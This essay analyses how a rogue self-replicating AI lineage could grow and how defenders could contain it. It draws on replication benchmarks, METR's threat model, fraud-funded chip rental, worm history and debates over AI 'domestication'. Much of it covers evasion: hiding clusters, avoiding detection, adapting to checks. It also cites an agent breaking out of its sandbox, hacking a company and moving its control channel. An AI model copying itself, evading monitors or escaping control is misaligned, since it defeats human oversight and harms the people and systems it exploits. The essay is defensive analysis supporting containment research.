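A defector that copies its weight file exactly gains numbers but no variety, so once defenders recognise one copy, selection has no better-hidden variant to favour. Random changes to the weights would add variety, but they helped little when Hintze tested them on tiny models that played a block-catching game. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, and average scores rose from 50% to only 57–60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Another twelve survived by disabling the line of code that made the changes, and then copied themselves exactly. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies had a fitness of zero, and all of them died out.

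This tendency towards exact copying helps defenders, but a defector could adapt without evolving. A capable agent could work out why defenders had caught some of its copies, rewrite its instructions and send the new version to the rest. Text is much easier to change usefully than weights, and the next copies would inherit the changes. In the last mode in the table, which Hintze calls "Lamarckian self-modification", each copy would also be trained on texts that it inherits and revises.

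Hintze's evolving models also had at most about 1.2 million weights, so they are weak evidence about models a million times larger. Hintze considers even these tiny models a risk, since evolving them into narrow tools for exploiting a security flaw could take little compute.

### Why teaching an offspring is uneconomic

A large model contains far more information than it could write into a genome, so its offspring would have to learn from it. Hintze tested this using Qwen3-0.6B as the parent, a model with 600 million weights trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The parent generated text, and a new model that started with random weights learned to match the parent's predictions for each next token.

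After training on two billion tokens, the child could reproduce the genome accurately enough for most of its own offspring to work. But on standard tests it had recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over random guessing. Copying the parent's file would have taken seconds, whereas producing this child took about two days on an H200 rented for a total of $100 to $200, or three days on a gaming card.

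More training would help, but slowly. Hintze estimates that training a child on ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and that training a population of 100 would take about four and a half years on one gaming card. In the best-fitting projection, the child's recovery of its parent's advantage levels off at about 41%, although a straight line fits the data equally well. If each generation kept only 41% of its parent's advantage, the third generation of offspring would have 7% of the original.

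A model this small also can't write a genome, and the smallest one that could is 45 times larger. If the computation needed grows in proportion to model size, teaching a child of the larger model with the same two billion tokens would take one H200 about three months and cost $4,500 to $9,000. A defector that can copy its weights therefore has little reason to reproduce by teaching, though that could change if hardware and training methods improved enough.

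### Success rates in tests

By 2024, Pan and colleagues had shown that an agent could copy its own weight file. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models with RepliBench, a set of tests for autonomous replication, and found that the models did not yet pose a credible threat but were improving rapidly. In 2026, Palisade Research reported that Qwen models copied themselves to another machine in 6% to 33% of attempts, and that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts to copy a Qwen model, up from a best rate of about 6% a year earlier, according to The Decoder.

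Opus 4.6's 81% success rate overstates how fast a lineage could grow, because Opus was copying another company's model. The copies would be Qwen agents, which succeed much less often. In Crawley and Tanaka's formula, if each success adds one agent and a tenth of the population disappears in the time each attempt takes, the population grows only if more than 10% of attempts succeed. Some Qwen models exceed that rate and others fall short of it.

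Real targets would also be harder, because the test machines had deliberate weaknesses. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such environments to "soft jelly". But the trend matters more than the exact rates, since stronger models than those tested were available in December 2026.

### METR's estimate and the problem of staying hidden

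METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, examined how large a rogue population could become in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It assumed that rogue agents could earn money from existing kinds of online fraud. A 5% share of the market for one kind of email scam would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR judged it plausible that a rogue population could run on the order of 10,000 H100 GPUs. Researchers who worked on the paper disagreed about how much the threat mattered, and METR gave it lower priority than other dangers.

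The revenue and the number of chips are roughly consistent. Hintze's rental price works out at $50 to $100 a day for an H200, so 10,000 of them would cost $180 million to $365 million a year. The same number of H100s would be less than a thousandth of the world's stock in January 2026. They would need about seven megawatts at the average power use implied by The Decoder's figures.

How many agents 10,000 chips could support depends on how many can share each running copy of the model. If two servers with eight H200s each could run 100 agents, 10,000 H200s would run 62,500. That would be a serious criminal organisation, but only a sixteenth the size of the restrained majority in the opening example. Smaller models would allow more agents, but each would be less capable.

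Hintze thinks a current large model spreading covertly would be easy to detect, because training, storing and running it takes so much computing. O'Reilly similarly argues that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very noticeable. A compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro is fifteen times that size.

This objection is strongest against a lineage that spreads by breaking into computers. A lineage that rents machines can download a public model as paying customers do every day, and heavy use of AI chips is normal in a data centre. Defenders would have to notice something else, such as a false identity or the fraud that pays the rent. Model size also protects defenders less over time, because models that run on consumer hardware match the performance of the best AI within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

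### How money, chips and power limit growth

The defector in the opening example doubled every day. A lineage that pays its way would usually be slower, because each copy has to earn enough to start the next. If it reinvests all its profits, its doubling time is roughly

0.693 × (cost of starting a cluster) / (daily profit per cluster)

Suppose a cluster consists of 16 H200s running Kimi K3.1 Pro, and each chip rents for $75 a day, so the cluster rents for $1,200 a day. Suppose also that the deposit and other costs of starting a cluster equal 30 days' rent, or $36,000, and that nobody shuts any clusters down. The lineage needs 625 clusters to reach 10,000 chips.

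| Daily earnings per cluster | Daily profit | Doubling time | Time from one cluster to 10,000 chips |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,500 | $300 | 83 days | 2.1 years |
| $2,400 | $1,200 | 21 days | 6 months |
| $4,800 | $3,600 | 7 days | 9 weeks |

If the majority stays the same size, such a lineage can grow only if its average cluster lasts long enough to earn the price of another. A cluster earning $2,400 a day needs 30 days to do that. If defenders shut clusters down after 20 days on average, the lineage would shrink. They could work much more slowly than they would need to against a lineage that doubles daily. Larger deposits or longer waiting periods for new customers would slow the lineage further.

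Each agent would probably earn less as the lineage grew, since the agents would compete for the same jobs or victims. At $75 a day per chip, 10,000 chips cost $274 million a year. If the lineage could earn no more than that, it would stop growing at 10,000 chips, even if millions were available.

A lineage running on stolen machines would pay no rent or deposits, so its doubling time would depend on how quickly it could find and break into machines. But few victims have 16 H200s, so it would probably have to use a smaller, less capable model or combine many machines, which would make each copy slower and easier to disrupt.

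The supply of chips would become a hard limit only later. If the lineage doubled every three weeks, ten more doublings would take it from 10,000 chips to more than ten million in seven months. That is about two-thirds of the January 2026 stock. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which means it doubled about every seven and a half months. Once the lineage held most of the chips, it could grow no faster than the total stock. A shortage of electricity to run the chips would limit its growth in the same way.

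Rising prices would slow the lineage before then. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A large new customer would therefore have to outbid others. If rent rose from $1,200 to $2,000 a day while earnings stayed at $2,400, daily profit would fall to $400 and the deposit would rise to $60,000. The doubling time would increase from 21 days to 104.

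The chips the defector could use are also concentrated in relatively few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A very large lineage would therefore find it hard to avoid using American machines.

### The majority's lead in capability

If the defector ran on an open-weight model, the majority would have access to better ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far an open-weight model lagged by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

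Open-weight models are further behind the frontier in the abilities that matter most for break-ins and defence. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

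Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with private data. These comparisons also leave out the stronger models that developers keep to themselves, which would add to the majority's lead.

A reasonable estimate of closed models' lead over open-weight models is therefore three to seven months, perhaps somewhat more. In that time, defenders can use closed models to look for weaknesses that open-weight models will later be able to find, but this helps only if the fixes reach users' computers. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, even though it was more than half a year behind the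 best closed models in cybersecurity.

A lineage that only made exact copies would fall further behind as AI improved. If it kept Kimi K3.1 Pro for a year and closed models continued to advance at the same pace, a three-month lag would grow to about 15 months. The lineage could avoid this by downloading each new open-weight model and passing on only its instructions and memory. The majority's lead would then stay at a few months, or vanish if the defector stole the weights of the best closed model.

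## Detection, enforcement and defence in practice

A capability lead of a few months helps the majority only if the majority finds the defector while its lineage is still small. People who run computer networks have faced a similar task since the 1980s, when they first dealt with worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. Worms are much simpler than AI agents, but defenders have more experience with worms and computer viruses than with any other self-copying software.

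### Worms that outran their defenders

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that reached an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris had tried to limit copying by making each new copy check whether the machine already had one and quit if it did. But administrators could have stopped the worm by faking a copy's presence, so he made one copy in seven stay regardless. That limit was far too loose, and copies piled up until many machines were too slow to use.

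Slammer, released on 25 January 2003, was much faster. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, 2003). *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), by the same group, explains that the worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which each copy sent to random addresses without waiting for a reply. Slammer is known to have infected at least 75,000 machines. At its initial rate, it would have grown from one machine to that number in a little over two minutes, but it took longer because the copies overloaded the network.

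Many sites began filtering Slammer's packets within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not slow the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Code Red, an earlier worm, doubled its infections every 37 minutes and reached more than 359,000 machines. If defenders had noticed Code Red at 1,000 machines and taken an hour to respond, it would have infected about 3,100 by then.

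The invasion condition shows how quickly defenders would have to work in each case. The last two rows cover the daily-doubling defector from the opening example and the lineage that rents clusters earning $2,400 a day.

| Replicator | Doubling time | Growth stops if the average copy survives less than |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Daily-doubling defector | 1 day | 35 hours |
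| Lineage that rents its clusters | 21 days | 30 days |

Nobody can investigate a machine in 12 seconds, so only automatic defences or software without the flaw could have stopped Slammer. A month is long enough for a cloud company to check a suspicious customer.

An AI agent that carried its own weights could not spread like Slammer. Kimi K3.1 Pro's compressed file would be nearly four billion times as large as Slammer's packet. An agent that copied only its instructions might fit into 60 kilobytes, the size of Nimda, another worm of that period, but it would depend on the company running its model.

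### Containment without eradication

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, shows how defenders can control a replicator without getting rid of it. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, but about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). The worm infected millions of machines, each of which tried to contact 250 new internet domains a day for instructions. Defenders had to block all of these domains, because the worm's author needed to register only one to send instructions.

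Software companies, researchers and the organisations that manage domain names formed a working group to do this. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domains a day, and the group had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation with more than 100 countries.

This made the defenders' task much harder than the number of domains alone suggests. If they had missed one domain in a thousand at random, they would have blocked all 250 on 78% of days. With 50,000 domains, they would have missed about 50 a day at the same rate. To have a 99% chance of blocking all 50,000 on a given day, they could miss only one domain in five million.

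The group mostly kept the malware's author from controlling the infected machines, and the attackers eventually abandoned them. But small errors let the author update part of the network, and nearly a million machines moved to the new version. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that some of these machines later installed a program that sold fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought.

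Cleaning the machines was much less successful. Asghari and colleagues studied 62 countries using records of infected machines that tried to contact the blocked domains. Six years after defenders had neutralised the worm, nearly a million machines were still infected. Several countries had set up national centres to notify owners and help them remove such programs, but the centres had no visible effect on how quickly machines were cleaned. Infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

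Conficker made removal harder by disabling Windows updates and popular antivirus programs. Some internet providers may also have decided that a neutralised worm was not worth removing. But the infected machines remained open to other attackers, and some carried GameoverZeus, a separate malware program.

Defenders can stop a lineage from growing for years without eradicating it, so they may have to continue enforcement permanently. If they halved a population of a million copies every year, they would need about 20 years to reduce it to one. If they then relaxed enforcement, and the last copy could still double every week, it would have about a million descendants in 20 weeks.

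Conficker was also easier to contain than a capable AI agent would be in one respect, because the infected machines could not improve the worm themselves. Its author wrote every new version, so defenders could largely stop the worm from changing by cutting the machines off from the author. Each copy of an AI agent might be able to write new versions itself. Cutting the copies off from one another would stop them from sharing improvements, but not from making them.

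### Who controls AI reproduction

How often defenders would face such a lineage depends partly on whether people continue to choose which AI systems get copied. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition already selects for selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads them at others' expense, whatever their intentions. AI systems in a competitive market meet the conditions for Darwinian selection because they vary, pass on their traits and are copied at different rates. An agent told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so Hendrycks expected companies using the less constrained agent to do better.

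*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, points out that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient. The two philosophers judge domestication by who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so they can select for obedience. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. On this view, AI becomes feral only if it reproduces without people choosing which systems are copied.

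Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition must favour dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators punish them. This comparison is less reassuring for limits on copying, because a plane crash kills the airline's own customers, while the victims of an agent that copies itself onto stolen machines may have no connection with its owner. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either, since people breed fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for lethality.

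In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They warn in the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

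They think the comparison with farm animals is misleading. Breeders mostly selected for traits such as milk yield or coat colour, which don't help an animal escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. That is good evidence that greater ability doesn't have to bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with a web browser and a cloud account could do a great deal of harm if its owner told it to multiply.

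Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that no central breeder exists once anyone can download and modify a model. Boudry answers that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either, and that having many breeders with different aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will develop in the same dangerous way. His reply is reasonable for AI in general, but a single careless or malicious breeder is enough to produce one defector.

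Domestication is also not always permanent. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have returned to the wild, notes that domestication can leave organisms poorly equipped to live without people, but some still do. A feral AI could similarly keep many habits from its training. Whether it kept its restraint in copying would depend on how it escaped, because someone who released it deliberately could remove that restraint first.

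*Reply to Boudry* (Müller et al., 2026) argues that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. If 10,000 independent tests find no defector, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level. A population of a million agents could then contain about 300 defectors. The number could be higher if agents behave differently when they recognise a test.

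Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged animals by their behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But breeders did make mistakes, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Farmers could stop planting a poisonous variety, but they might have had more trouble controlling one that spread without being planted.

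Two readers of Boudry's essay objected more directly, citing a recent incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By one reader's account, an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox (a sealed test environment), hacked the company and kept moving its control channel between public services over a weekend. The reader called this a form of self-preservation, which Boudry would dispute. But an agent can escape control without having evolved a drive to do so, and defenders would still have to find it.

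The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, accepts that feral AI would be dangerous, and expects some AI systems to become feral eventually. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon this might happen and how well defenders would cope.

### Whether containment breeds evasion

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry predict that imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for whatever helps a system escape that control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Bacteria have become resistant to antibiotics in this way, and insects to pesticides.

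A hypothetical lineage has 10,000 ordinary copies and one that is harder to find. Both kinds copy themselves at 0.693 per week. Defenders remove ordinary copies at 0.9 per week and evasive copies at 0.5. If the evasive copy's line survives and grows at its average rate, the numbers change as follows.

| Week | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
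| 12 | 834 | 10 | 844 |
| 23 | 86 | 85 | 170 |
| 36 | 6 | 1,041 | 1,047 |
| 48 | 0 | 10,551 | 10,551 |

For more than five months, defenders would see the lineage shrink and might conclude they were winning. They could then cut their spending just as the evasive copies were taking over. A falling count is therefore poor evidence of success unless defenders also check whether the remaining copies have become harder to catch.

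The example doesn't show that defenders should have left the lineage alone. Without enforcement, the ordinary copies would have doubled every week. The evasive line also had about a 72% chance of dying out early, by the formula for a single founder.

Evasion may also slow a lineage's growth, because a copy that avoids large data centres, sends little traffic and waits between break-ins will probably reproduce less often. If hiding cut the evasive copies' reproduction rate to 0.35 per week, their population would also shrink at a removal rate of 0.5. The comparison with antibiotics is most worrying when a lineage can hide without growing much more slowly.

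Doctors reduce the risk of resistance by giving several drugs at once, and defenders could combine detection methods in the same way. If one copy in 10,000 can evade an identity check and one in 10,000 can evade a network traffic check, only one in 100 million can evade both, provided the two abilities are independent. But a capable agent could study both checks and design a single way to evade them. Müller and colleagues warn that AI systems can pass on what they learn and improve by design, whereas bacteria have to wait for useful mutations. Defenders can also design improvements, so the outcome depends on which side learns faster.

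Boudry accepts that attempts to eradicate feral AI would select for evasion, and that stamping it out completely would probably be very hard. But he expects a continuing arms race rather than a victory for feral AI. Attackers have written new computer viruses for decades, including some that change their own code, and defenders have usually caught up long before every computer was infected. Parasites also rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

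The malware record is fairly good evidence about programs that people write for profit, because those people usually need the internet and their victims' computers to keep working. Conficker's operators could not have sold fake antivirus software to people whose computers no longer ran. An unrestrained replicator might have no such reason to stop. The biological record is also incomplete, since parasites that exterminated their hosts, including any contagious cancers that did so, would be missing from it.

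An arms race also stays balanced only while both sides adapt at similar speeds. Boudry acknowledges an exception if a rogue AI improved itself so fast that nobody could respond, but considers this very implausible. A footnote mentions another exception, the several species of large animal that humans drove to extinction. Boudry answers that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated AIs, while the mammoths had no comparable allies. This reply is sensible if the domesticated AIs are about as capable as the feral ones and people use them for defence.

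### Means of enforcement

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend in their paper's summary that human control over AI reproduction be centralised, "absolute and complete". No measure available today comes close. But defenders can stop a lineage from growing without perfect control if they remove copies faster than it makes them, and several measures could help them do that.

Controlling chips and hosting would work best against large models and would do little against small models on home computers. A company that rents out chips could verify each customer's identity, demand a larger deposit and investigate sudden growth. If these measures doubled the cost of starting a cluster from $36,000 to $72,000, the lineage that doubles every 21 days would take 42 days to double. These rules would also slow honest start-ups, expose customers' business to scrutiny and give a few companies more power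 over who can use AI.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators examine whether an AI system can become a lineage. Regulators would check whether it can start new instances, pass on changes, produce variation, face selection and reach outside resources such as cloud services. High-impact agents would need a record of their ancestry and a revocable digital signature, and they could not rent cloud computers on their own.

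A rule that applied only to systems with all these properties would miss a defector that copies itself exactly, because it produces no variation. Such a defector could still outgrow the majority, so the ability to start and pay for new instances matters more for containment than the ability to evolve.

Registration has an advantage over looking for suspicious behaviour when rogue agents are rare, because most alarms about behaviour can then be false. Suppose there are a million legitimate agents and 100 rogue ones, and a detector catches 99% of the rogue agents while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would flag 99 rogue agents and 1,000 legitimate ones, so 91% of its alarms would be false. Once there were 10,000 rogue agents, only 9% of the alarms would be false, but the rogue agents would be harder to remove.

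If hosts ran only signed agents, they could refuse an unknown agent without proving that it was dangerous. This would protect only the hosts that checked signatures, and a defector might steal a valid signature, much as the Cape honeybee clone imitated a queen's signals. Whoever issued the signatures could also shut out competitors or critics. Having several independent issuers might reduce that risk, but each would be another target for the defector.

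Defensive agents could search for rogue copies much faster than human investigators. Boudry expects domesticated AIs to hunt feral ones, and Hendrycks proposed that cooperative AIs band together against any that seek power. Hendrycks warned that such an alliance works only while no member is stronger than the rest combined, and that its members might collude against people. Even well-meant hunters could do damage if they copied themselves from machine to machine, as the Slammer worm did. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic caused cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

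It may be better to remove the weaknesses that a replicator could use. Programmers can prove mathematically that software lacks certain flaws, and a computer can check the proof. Suitable proofs can rule out buffer overflows, the kind of memory error that Slammer and Conficker both exploited. This work has traditionally been slow. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI systems that write proofs could extend verification to much more software.

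However, a proof covers only the property and conditions it states. For instance, a proof that a program safely handles inputs up to a certain size does not cover larger ones. A proof also cannot stop someone from stealing a password or renting a computer under a false name. Users must also install the corrected software. Microsoft had released patches before Slammer and Conficker appeared, but many machines still lacked them.

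The most drastic measures would act on the whole world at once. RAND, an American research institute, assessed three of them in 2025: high-altitude nuclear explosions that would disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system. It did not find any of them dependable. The explosions would wreck hospitals, power grids and many of the defenders' own machines. An internet shutdown would stop copies from spreading between sites, but those already running could continue, and defenders would have to remove them before reconnecting. Given how slowly people removed the Conficker worm, removing them could take far longer than most economies could function offline.

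Severe measures are also hard to use early, because few governments would accept the damage they cause while the defector was still small. Smaller measures that affect only suspicious accounts or particular data centres are therefore much more useful against a lineage that defenders find early.

Müller and colleagues think the stakes justify strict rules even without scientific certainty. Boudry objects that precaution can itself cause harm, citing restrictions on nuclear power that led to more deaths from air pollution. This objection is fair against controls that stop most useful AI, but much weaker against checking who rents large numbers of chips, since the check imposes little on most people and would also help against ordinary fraud.

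### The defenders' handicaps

Defenders might be slow to use even good tools. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2022 that people with well-behaved AI would be at a disadvantage against out-of-control AI. Defenders obey laws, worry about making things worse and hesitate to give their own AI much freedom. They also have to protect everything people depend on, while an attacker can choose its target.

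For years, defenders recorded the internet addresses of machines infected with Conficker, but the machines belonged to other people, who often did nothing. A rogue agent would not need an owner's permission to break in. If self-limiting agents may act only with that permission, the removal rate depends on how many owners respond and agree.

The law helps defenders too. Governments and domain registries had the authority to block Conficker's domains, and police in several countries arrested people connected with its fake antivirus business in 2011. A restrained majority can freeze bank accounts, order a data centre to disconnect a customer and, if necessary, cut off the electricity. A defector has to find a way around all these measures. Prior agreements between countries and companies would shorten the delay, as the working group found when it needed so many registries at once.

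Waiting for approval matters more when the defector replicates quickly. If each removal takes a day to approve, a lineage that doubles daily will be twice as large by the time defenders act, while one that doubles every 21 days will be only 3% larger. People can therefore closely supervise enforcement against a slow lineage, but against a fast one they would have to decide in advance what defensive agents may do on their own.

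The need to protect everything is harder to overcome. If guarding a target takes as many resources as attacking it, a majority with 99% of all resources can match the defector's full strength at only 99 targets. The world has far more power stations, water systems and hospitals than that. So a small defector could do enormous damage before anyone removed it, especially if it used a biological weapon or another method that spreads by itself.

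But keeping the defector from outgrowing the majority is a different task from preventing all damage. Defenders have to find the defector's copies, and the more copies there are, the more likely defenders are to find some. If each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of being discovered each week, defenders will find about ten a week. Any one of them might reveal how the others communicate, pay their bills or choose their targets. Researchers worked out from the Conficker worm's code which domains it would try to contact each day, so they could block those domains before the worm's author could use them.

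Defenders also start with most of the chips, money and trained people, and with somewhat better AI. These advantages are largest before the lineage has spread. If the majority waits until it agrees that the threat is serious, the lineage may pass the containment threshold, after which caution has much worse consequences. Byrnes's argument therefore applies most strongly to defenders who have not prepared.

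### Whether a shutdown could be complete

The remaining dispute is whether people could ever shut down every copy of a rogue AI with roughly human abilities. METR estimated that a rogue population might run on about 10,000 H100s, and doubted that authorities could reliably shut it down if it spread over many small, hidden clusters. Criminals hide servers from the police, and an AI of similar ability could presumably learn to do the same. It could also leave inactive copies of its files in places that nobody checks.

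Sceptics can reply that a working lineage is much harder to hide than a file, because it needs chips, electricity and a steady income, and must deal with companies that keep records. Hintze and O'Reilly also expect current models to be detected because of their size. For these reasons, a large hidden population is unlikely to last, but the same reasons apply less to a few copies of a small model, or to a group whose owner has a legitimate business as cover.

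Suppose a lineage has 1,000 hidden clusters, and defenders find and shut down 5% of the remaining ones each week. If the lineage started no new clusters, defenders would need about two and a half years to get down to the last one. If the average cluster started one replacement every 20 weeks, the number would hardly fall at all, despite steady arrests and seizures.

However, a lineage that copies itself slowly enough to stay hidden does not outgrow the self-limiting agents, because it has to behave much like them. If it speeds up, it becomes easier to find. It could still wait until defenders lose interest, open-weight models improve or chips get cheaper. Bodies and insect colonies face the same problem, since new cancer cells and egg-laying workers keep appearing and have to be policed continually.

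A few surviving copies would matter more if they could build a weapon or recover from almost nothing than if they could only commit fraud. Shutting down every copy is therefore much more important when the defector is highly capable than when it is merely good at copying itself. A highly capable defector would also be harder to find.
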